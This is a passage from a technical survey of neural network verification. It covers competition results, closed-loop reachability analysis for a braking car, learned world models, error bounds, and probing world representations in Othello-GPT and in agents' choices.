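A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGGNet16, the largest network, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, and a small change leaves most units unable to switch. The transformers were tiny but hard to verify. A transformer multiplies computed numbers by one another and uses a smooth function called softmax, so it does not break up into finitely many linear cases.

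These percentages do not predict how often verification will succeed on a new network. The people who proposed the image sets removed many easy problems, and the time limits were short, often 100 seconds. Even with 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems in a separate test on networks trained to be easy to certify.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller event in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with 16 sets in the main track and seven tools in the final ranking. The points for right and wrong answers were the same as in 2026, and α,β-CROWN also won. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second in 2025 but fourth in 2026, when it lost many points for 86 wrong answers on the sentence classifiers. Total scores cannot measure progress between the two years because they compare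 each tool with the best one in that year's competition. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include problems designed for year-to-year comparison.

### Wrong proofs and rounded numbers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of the incorrect answers were invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because the organisers usually learn of it only when another tool finds a counterexample.

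On the ViT set, the tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The set's proposers had filtered out most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The competition provides little evidence about whether ACT's 200 reported proofs are correct.

SobolBox, another entrant, reports that properties hold without proving them. It samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and its developer describes the resulting "holds" answers as unsound. It still solved two whole sets without an error, so a points table cannot replace a proof that someone can check. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include having tools produce such a proof for every property they claim holds.

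Rounding can also make a correct proof fail for the program that runs the network. The earlier proof that the gate network lowers the gate whenever a train is approaching holds in exact arithmetic. At 1,000 metres, x is 0.5 and y is exactly 0, so the gate comes down. But ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot store 1.2 or 0.2 exactly, and it gives a y of about −6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below zero and raises the gate. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding happens to go the other way, and the gate comes down.

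Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must respect the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

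### What local robustness certifies

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, or robustness to small changes in a given image. For a classifier, this means the predicted label must stay the same. If colour values range from 0 to 255, a bound of ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8, and a proof covers every combination of such changes.

Researchers summarise many of these proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any allowed change. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs:

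| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger change are much less accurate to begin with. More accurate networks can also be harder to certify. For the smaller change, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is lower and the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often.

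Each proof covers only inputs close to one test image. Certified accuracy estimates how often such proofs would succeed on new images from a car's camera, if those images resemble the test set.

Some problem sets are meant to describe more meaningful changes. MetaRoom, a set for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The allowed movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The verifiers solved nearly all of these problems, but a robot's camera moves much farther than the problems allow.

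The sentence classifiers in safeNLP detect, for instance, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier works on 30 of them. The proposers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This property failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. A failure may lie at a point that no real sentence produces, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, so neither a proof nor a counterexample establishes how the classifier treats sentences with that meaning. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

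Some properties cover every state of a system. In the cersyve set, the property to be proved is that a network that marks states as safe does so correctly over the whole range of states. These networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

### The distance to large models

The ViT set is the competition's closest match to modern language models, which are also transformers. Its proposers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate pieces of the input to one another). The networks label about 60 per cent of images correctly.

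In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from 2024. It has roughly 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the larger ViT network and 50 times as many as VGGNet16. Even so, it is small by current standards.

Faster computers would not close the whole gap. A verifier that could handle 7 billion parameters would still need a property to prove, and a small change in a language model's numerical input does not correspond to a small change in a sentence's meaning.

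### Do neural systems have inherent limits?

Chiatti and colleagues claim that the assurances neural systems can give are inherently limited, and conclude that symbolic approaches to assurance will remain essential. They cite only *The Price of Meaning* for the claim about limits. That paper is about memory, and its theorems cover systems that store items as points in a space and retrieve those close enough to a query.

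According to one theorem about forgetting, the chance of retrieving any particular old item falls to zero as similar items keep arriving without limit. Another theorem, about false recall, applies to a system that scores words by a linear formula and accepts those above a threshold. If "bed" scores 0.8, "dream" scores 0.9 and "sleep" lies halfway between them, "sleep" scores 0.85. Any threshold that accepts the first two words also accepts "sleep", even if it was never on the list.

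Ray Barman and colleagues tested this with 24 published word lists, each paired with a related word that was missing from it. A database that retrieves by similarity wrongly accepted 58 per cent of the missing words as belonging to their lists. Qwen2.5-7B, a neural network, accepted none of them, because the list was in its prompt and it could compare the words directly. The researchers treat putting the list in the prompt, like using exact records or external symbolic verifiers, as a workaround that the theorems do not cover.

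These results do not support the claim about assurance. They show that certain memory systems make certain errors, but assurance depends on whether someone can establish what a given system does. A proof that a system will accept "sleep" is reliable knowledge about that system. The 1,982 properties that α,β-CROWN proved also show that neural networks can satisfy a specification and that a verifier can often confirm it. The paper does support the narrower recommendation that a system needing exact recall should keep an exact record.

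NP-completeness is a better candidate for an inherent limit, but it does not favour symbolic systems. The underlying problem, 3-SAT, is about logical formulas, so checking a large set of rules can be just as hard in the worst case. The stronger argument for symbolic systems is still that their symbols have stated meanings.

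## Checking a network together with a model of its surroundings

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and they verify it by checking the network together with a model of how its surroundings respond to each action.

### One step of the loop

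Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of the loop as

> next(s) = { s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + w)·δ, for every w in W and ξ in Ξ }.

Here s is the state, and the sensor h turns s and outside conditions ξ, such as the lighting, into an observation. The controller u chooses an action, B determines which parts of the state the action affects, and F gives the change that would happen without the action. The disturbance w could be a gust of wind, and δ is the length of the step. The result is a set of states because ξ and w can vary.

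Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced a benchmark in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every 0.05 seconds the controller chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1, and then

> d′ = d − 0.05v
> v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

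The car therefore slows by 2.53 metres per second each second without braking, and by 7.93 with full braking.

A verifier starts from a set of states, bounds the observations they can produce, then the actions, then the next states, and repeats from those. Suppose the car is 20 to 21 metres away and travelling at 10 to 10.5 metres per second, and the verifier has shown that the braking command lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One step later, the distance is between 19.475 and 20.5 metres and the speed is between 9.71 and 10.27 metres per second.

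The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from the given starting states. If the bounds contain the whole reachable set and no unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed. Sometimes the bounds stop changing, and the proof then covers all later steps. Cai and colleagues found this for an aircraft steering along a taxiway, where the bounds settled around the centre line after 22 to 26 seconds.

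### Why the bounds grow

The bounds usually contain states that the system cannot reach. This over-approximation is sound because the extra states can make a proof fail but cannot lead the verifier to prove a false claim. However, the verifier must also start the next step from these extra states, so the excess accumulates.

Suppose a car's position p is between −1 and 1 metre from the centre line, and the controller shifts it by −p, which puts the car at 0. A verifier that bounds the position and the shift separately, each between −1 and 1, gives a range of −2 to 2 for the new position. This range doubles at every step, and after ten steps it reaches 1,024 metres in each direction.

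Cai and colleagues reduce this error by adding the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer. The verifier can then keep p as a variable and cancel it, as linear bounds do inside a network.

A different error comes from rounding. Earlier methods divided the states into a grid of cells and, after each step, marked every cell that the bounds touched. In the braking benchmark a cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed (59.4 to 60 metres, 0 to 0.3 metres per second), the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, which is just enough to enter the next cell. The method then marks that whole cell as reachable, including the edge nearest the obstacle, so in the following step the bounds touch the cell after that. Eventually the marked cells reach the obstacle, although a real car at this speed would stop within three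 steps and move less than 3 centimetres, even without braking.

Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe when they rounded after every step. They then joined several steps into one larger network, which is called unrolling, and rounded only at the end. This proved 384 cells safe with two steps joined and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 (38.7 per cent) undecided. Unrolling more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

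When the controller made 10 decisions a second instead of 20, the car became slightly more dangerous but much easier to verify. The number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7 per cent, while the share of undecided cells fell to 7.4 per cent. An undecided cell may result from the grid and the step length, so it is weak evidence of danger.

### Working back from the collision

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. One step before a collision, the braking car, travelling at speed v, must be within 0.05v metres of the obstacle, which is half a metre at 10 metres per second. Two steps before, it must be within 0.1v − 0.0025a metres, where a is its deceleration. The verifier uses the smallest possible deceleration, 2.53, to avoid missing any dangerous state, which gives just under a metre at the same speed. Any starting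 state outside the final set is safe for the number of steps computed.

Engineers can also work backward from the goal, which here is a stationary car, to find a set of states that are all guaranteed to reach it. The verifier therefore has to leave out any state that might not reach the goal.

Backward bounds accumulate excess too, but they can be combined with forward bounds. Akinwande and colleagues compute forward bounds for part of the run and then work back from the collision to the same moment. If the two resulting sets of states do not overlap, no run that starts in the cell can end in a collision.

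### When the sensor is a camera

In the braking benchmark, the controller reads the true speed, but a perception network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image. Nobody has a formula for h here, so researchers replace the camera with a *perception surrogate*, a generative model g(s, z) that produces an image from the state s and additional numbers z, called latents. The surrogate and the controller together form one network whose input is the state, so a verifier can bound its output.

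Sydney Katz and colleagues did this in 2022 for the taxiing aircraft, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network produces images from the state and random noise, and a second network learns to distinguish them from camera images. Training the generator against this second network makes its images more realistic. Cai and colleagues also used GANs for the braking benchmark.

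The noise lets a GAN produce different images of the same state, but training does not connect the noise values to anything physical. The GAN for the grayscale braking benchmark has four noise values, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof covers every combination, but nobody can say whether those combinations include dusk or a wet road. Other researchers have used a model that produces one image for each state, which is easier to verify but leaves out all variation in the conditions.

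Akinwande and colleagues built a surrogate whose latents are physical quantities. For the colour version of the benchmark, they recorded images in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with the sun's altitude in each drive. This altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, is the model's only latent, so a proof that covers all its values covers every altitude of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead.

The model's structure helps to keep the latent to that role. The state enters at the first layer and determines the geometry of the scene. The latent enters near the end, where it changes a layer's values h to

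> (1 + γ(z))h + β(z),

with γ and β the same across the whole image for each channel, such as the red part of the colours. The latent can thus make a scene brighter or redder, but it has little power to move the obstacle. The model has only 28,591 parameters, and standard verifiers can bound all of its operations. Akinwande and colleagues call it a world model, although it produces only the view. The car's motion still comes from the two written equations.

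Images from the new model resemble unseen test images more closely than the GAN's do, scoring 0.823 against 0.489 in colour on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. This comparison is biased towards the new model, which trained on drives from the same collection as the test images and received the sun's altitude for each one. The taxiing results are better evidence, because there the smaller GAN had the advantage of being derived from a GAN trained on the test images. It still scored lower, at 0.849 against 0.904 for a new model of the same size.

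### What the braking proofs cover

The checking procedure starts with the methods that need the least computation. For each of the 10,000 cells, it simulates 5,000 random starts and labels the cell falsified if any of them leads to a collision. It then runs forward analysis on the other cells, adjusting the linear bounds and splitting a cell into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. It applies unrolling to the cells that remain undecided, and finally the combination of forward and backward analysis. The analysis covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to stop without braking.

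| Surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, sun altitude as latent | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure decided every cell in the grayscale benchmark, including the 38.7 per cent that had been undecided. Nearly all of those cells were safe, so the earlier failures came from loose bounds. Backward analysis produced the most proofs, 3,774 of the 6,536, while unrolling decided only three cells. The researchers do not yet know why unrolling helped so little.

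At full braking, a car travelling at v metres per second needs about v²/15.86 metres to stop, or 57 metres from a speed of 30 metres per second. From about 32 per cent of the starting states, no controller could prevent a collision, so the large number of falsified cells does not mean that the controller is poor.

The complete result is for the old GAN, whose noise values have no known physical meaning. For the model with a physical latent, the procedure had resolved 82 per cent of the cells and had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

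They also replaced the perception network in the colour version with a simpler one. The original network uses attention, the operation that makes transformers hard to verify. In a test with ten GPU-hours for each network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 for the convolutional network.

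All the colour images came from one simulated town, and the model has no latent variable for rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar street. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They also do not claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

A real photograph will almost never match a generated image pixel for pixel, but the proof would still apply if the perception network's distance estimate from every real image fell within the range the verifier allowed for that state. Akinwande and colleagues compare the estimates from simulated camera images with those from generated ones, but they report only the median and the middle half, and an estimate outside that half could lead to a collision.

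### Models that learn how the world changes

Two equations describe the car's motion, but nobody has equations for a kitchen or a crowded street, so researchers train networks to predict what will happen next. Zhu distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as video frames, from models that compress the observations into a latent representation and predict how that changes.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the latest in a line of systems that learn to act inside their own predictions. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. Another predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the player's actions. A policy then learns by trial and error entirely within these predictions. This is attractive for robots, because a half-trained robot can cause damage in the real world.

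Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. To test its predictions, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside its model of the game, such as building a wall, and succeeded at 14. In the best earlier model, the person completed five, and large structures tended to fill the scene after the player had placed a few blocks. In the real game, Dreamer 4's policy made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. No earlier system had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

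The model still has gaps that matter for verification. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a lava pit that left the screen earlier may be missing when the player turns back. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A proof about runs inside this model could be correct and still not account for the pit.

Meta's V-JEPA models can make predictions without generating images. During training, an encoder turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor learns to output the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the hidden parts. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) used web video and a small amount of robot data to train a version that can plan a robot's movements. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this version takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates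 pixels takes about four minutes.

The training method has a loophole, because an encoder that gave the same list for every video would make every prediction perfect. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-JEPA 2.1* that developers add safeguards against this. But less extreme losses of information can remain. When the researchers used a single linear layer to read the depth of a scene from the previous model's representation, the error on a standard indoor test was 0.682. For V-JEPA 2.1, they also trained the model to predict the visible parts, made it larger and gave it more data. The error fell to 0.307, and a robot using the new model succeeded at grasping objects 20 per cent more often.

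The older model was already good enough to plan with, even though distances were hard to recover from its representation. A requirement such as "stay two metres from people" depends on those distances, so showing that a model predicts its own latents well is not enough to show that a verifier can use it.

### Why good prediction is not yet assurance

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe where people intend to use it. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that accurate prediction alone does not provide that confidence. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse, and whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold.

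A model learns from what people or machines did in the past. Suppose its data come from drivers who slow down in fog. The model may correctly predict few collisions in fog, because those drivers were careful. If a new policy keeps driving at full speed, the same prediction is badly wrong. The data contain an association between fog and collisions under the old behaviour, but the engineer is asking about an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the system.

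Zou's argument is conceptual, without an experiment, and it applies to some learned models more than others. Dreamer 4 takes actions as inputs, so an engineer can use it to predict the effects of a change in behaviour. Those predictions are still only as good as the data for that action in that situation.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a high benchmark score for one component does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly. Information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and some of it can be lost at each boundary.

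### How small errors add up

Even if an engineer solves these problems and can read the unsafe states directly from a learned model, the model's probabilities will still be slightly wrong. How much this weakens a guarantee depends on the error per step and the number of steps.

The usual measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a pedestrian steps into the road with probability 0.003 and the model's figure is 0.002, the distance is at least 0.001.

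For each state s, let P(· | s) be the true distribution of the next state under the policy, and let Q(· | s) be the model's. Assume that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, and that the distance between P(· | s) and Q(· | s) is at most ε for every s. Suppose the real system and the model start in the same state and run side by side. By a standard result in probability theory, their next states can be drawn jointly so that each keeps its own distribution and the two differ with probability at most ε.

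If the draws agree, both runs are in the same state again and the argument repeats. The chance that they agree for all T steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so

> P(the runs differ within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

Runs that never differ either both reach an unsafe state or both avoid one. The true and modelled risks can therefore differ only because of runs that do separate, which gives

> |true risk within T steps − modelled risk within T steps| ≤ Tε.

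With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two risks can differ by up to 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the modelled risk is 1 per cent, the true risk could therefore be as high as 11 per cent.

The bound is pessimistic if the model's errors don't affect safety, such as getting the colour of passing cars wrong. But it is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose the model is right about everything except a fault that causes an accident with probability 0.001 at each step. A modelled risk of 1 per cent over 100 steps then corresponds to a true risk of about 10.4 per cent.

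Longer periods require much smaller errors. Over the braking benchmark's 238 steps, ε = 0.001 allows a difference of almost 24 percentage points. An hour of driving with 20 decisions a second has 72,000 steps, so keeping the difference to one percentage point would require an ε of about 0.00000014.

The bound also needs a model that gives probabilities, but the V-JEPA predictor outputs a single representation for each situation. If the true outcome can vary continuously, the total variation distance between a single prediction and the distribution of outcomes is 1, which makes the bound useless. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a distribution, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, only theory and toy experiments support it.

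### Errors where there are no data

Establishing ε is hard even for one familiar state. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an event has a probability below 0.001, an engineer needs about 3,000 observations from that state without the event. A grid of 10,000 cells would require 30 million observations, and these would bound the probability of only one kind of event, whereas total variation distance covers every possible event. With camera images, the same state practically never occurs twice, so the engineer has to assume that similar scenes lead to similar outcomes.

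A model's average error on test data does not help much either. The test data usually come from the same places and behaviour as the training data, but the bound is valid only if ε holds in every state the new policy visits.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because none of the data include the forklifts that use it. The true ε there could be large, and nothing in the robot's data would reveal it. Optimising a policy inside the model makes this worse, because a route looks better when the model has missed its dangers.

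Delgrange proposes measuring how far a learned model differs from the real environment while the robot is still learning. One way to do this is with bisimulation metrics, which treat two states as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states with similar probabilities. Researchers have used these metrics to estimate the error of compressed, learned models. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume either that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state.

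He proposes estimating the error separately for each region and updating it as new data arrive. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would avoid it or explore it carefully. The error would also determine how far ahead the robot may rely on the model. By the bound above, an ε of 0.0001 in the corridor would allow 100 steps before the true and modelled risks could differ by more than one percentage point. In the shortcut, where ε is unknown, the model could not support a guarantee for even one step.

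The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea. Even if the estimates worked, someone would still have to collect data in the shortcut, and a robot collecting it would be driving among forklifts on an uncertified route.

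## Reading a world model out of a trained network

Engineers train world models such as Dreamer 4 to make predictions, but many other networks learn only to continue a sequence or choose actions. If such a network still contained a usable description of its surroundings, a verifier could work from that description, and nobody would have to write one.

Researchers mean two things by a world model inside a network. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues use it for a prediction of which states follow from a given state and action. Verification needs both kinds of model. At the railway crossing, a checker has to identify where the train is now and where it can be at the next reading.

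### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colour of the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. They gave it each game as a list of moves, using one symbol for each of the 60 squares that start empty, and included no boards or rules in the training data. After 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of new positions, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers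 trained another copy on games that began with just three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the board inside the network with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here it had to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer:

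| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because a two-layer probe is itself a small neural network. It might work out the board from traces of the moves, which even an untrained network's activations contain. But the same probe was wrong a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so its low error on the trained network must come mostly from what that network had learned.

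Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was not linear. According to *MetaOthello*, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes suffice if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Suppose an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply it by another activation that encodes whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

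The first linear probes failed because the experimenters had chosen different categories from those in the network. Othello has only a few plausible categories to try, but an engineer looking for "pedestrian" in a car's network has many more. If a probe failed, the engineer would not know whether the network lacked the concept or the probe used the wrong definition.

The representation does not require a large network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and that probes of a given layer did about equally well in small and large models.

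Even the best two-layer probe is too inaccurate for a proof. Its error rate of 1.7 per cent per square means about one wrong square per board, and a single wrong square can change which moves are legal.

### Changing the board inside the network

A network can contain information without using it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. With x for the activations, B′ for the edited board and L for the probe's error in predicting B′, each step was

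> x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each of the last five layers, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also worked, though less well.

If the network uses this representation, its predictions should now be the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers compared the two and counted every legal move that was missing and every illegal move that appeared. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from examples, so this is good evidence that it computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

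The researchers also changed one square at a time to find which squares each prediction depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. An engineer could use the same method to check whether a car brakes because of the pedestrian or because of something else in the scene.

However, the edits did not always work. They averaged 0.12 errors per board, so up to 12 per cent of the boards may have contained at least one error.

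### Why legal predictions are not enough

Valid next-step predictions are weak evidence that a network has a world model. Suppose a network learns to continue a log of trains going "in" and "out" of a depot with room for 100. No train can leave when the depot is empty or enter when it is full. If the depot rarely fills up, a network that always predicts "in" will almost never make an impossible prediction, even though it does not count trains.

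Suppose instead that the network lists every event that could come next. The depot holds one train after the log "in" and two after "in, in". In both cases the next event could be "in" or "out", so the correct lists are identical. The difference appears only over two steps, because "out, out" is possible after the second log but not the first. A network that treats the two logs alike can list the next events correctly after both and still be wrong about whether one departure empties the depot.

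A consistent model has to pass two tests. First, logs that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, so "in" and "in, out, in" should be interchangeable. Second, logs that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation. If a network fails the first test, no table of states and transitions matches its predictions, so a verifier has no such table to check.

Othello has the same structure, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues measured the legality of the top prediction, the accuracy of the probes and the effect of edits. Each of these measurements concerns a single position, so they do not show that the network's predictions are consistent from one position to the next.

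*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also criticises the original study's method, which trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares and so could not measure whether the squares form a meaningful whole. The paper tests seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, without such probes and presents the results as more direct evidence that these models learn the board.

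### A model in the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues look only at a network's choices, not its activations. They prove that the choices of any sufficiently competent agent contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, whatever the agent's design or training.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent always observes the exact state. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that never change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. This last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a crash that destroys the car, and safety requirements are often about such events.

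The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

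Suppose an engineer wants to know the probability p that a robot gets through a certain door when it pushes. She gives the robot an either-or goal:

> Either turn left, then push the door 10 times and get through **at most** k times, or turn right, then push the door 10 times and get through **more than** k times.

The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative, so a competent robot has to turn towards the likelier one. If p is 0.3, the chances are:

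| k | At most k | More than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so the engineer estimates p as 3/10. She needs to watch only the robot's first turn, not its push on the door. A robot with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete transition model.

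### What the bound allows

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds one more. A goal with m attempts therefore has depth 2m + 1. If D is the depth, the theorem guarantees that

> |estimated p − true p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and a depth of 101, which means 50 attempts, the bound is about 0.07 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.001, the bound falls to about 0.0045, but that is more than four times p.

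The door example shows why rare outcomes are hard to recover. If p is 0.001, the chance of never getting through in 50 attempts is 95 per cent, so a perfect robot turns left even at k = 0. It does the same for every p below about 0.014, because "never" is still more likely than not. It makes the same choices whether the event is impossible or happens once in 75 attempts, so the estimate is 0 in both cases.

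If the event is an accident, this error is serious, because small risks per step add up over a long run and a verifier using the extracted model would report no risk. The engineer would need at least 693 attempts, or a depth of 1,387, to distinguish 0.001 from 0 with these goals. The depth would have to be about 200,000 for the bound to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of p.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, need not learn low-probability transitions. They regard this as natural, since such an agent can manage with a model of the common ones. But a safety case also needs to cover rare transitions, because these are often the dangerous ones.

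### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and asked each one to choose between either-or goals of various depths. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
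|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped little when the agent had seen only 500 steps, presumably because its own knowledge was then the main source of error.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that the procedure can work on agents that are not fully competent. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each planned with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from choices alone, but does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

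### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, one cannot recover transition probabilities from these agents' choices. For example, if every action in some state has the same effect, any choice is optimal for the next step whatever the probabilities are, so the choice carries no information about them.

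*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. It does its job without predicting anything. Brooks's robots, which connected sensing directly to action, may be similar.

The procedure works only on agents that accept many different goals. It can't be used on the gate network at the crossing, because that network's only input is a distance, so nobody can give it an either-or goal.

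### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

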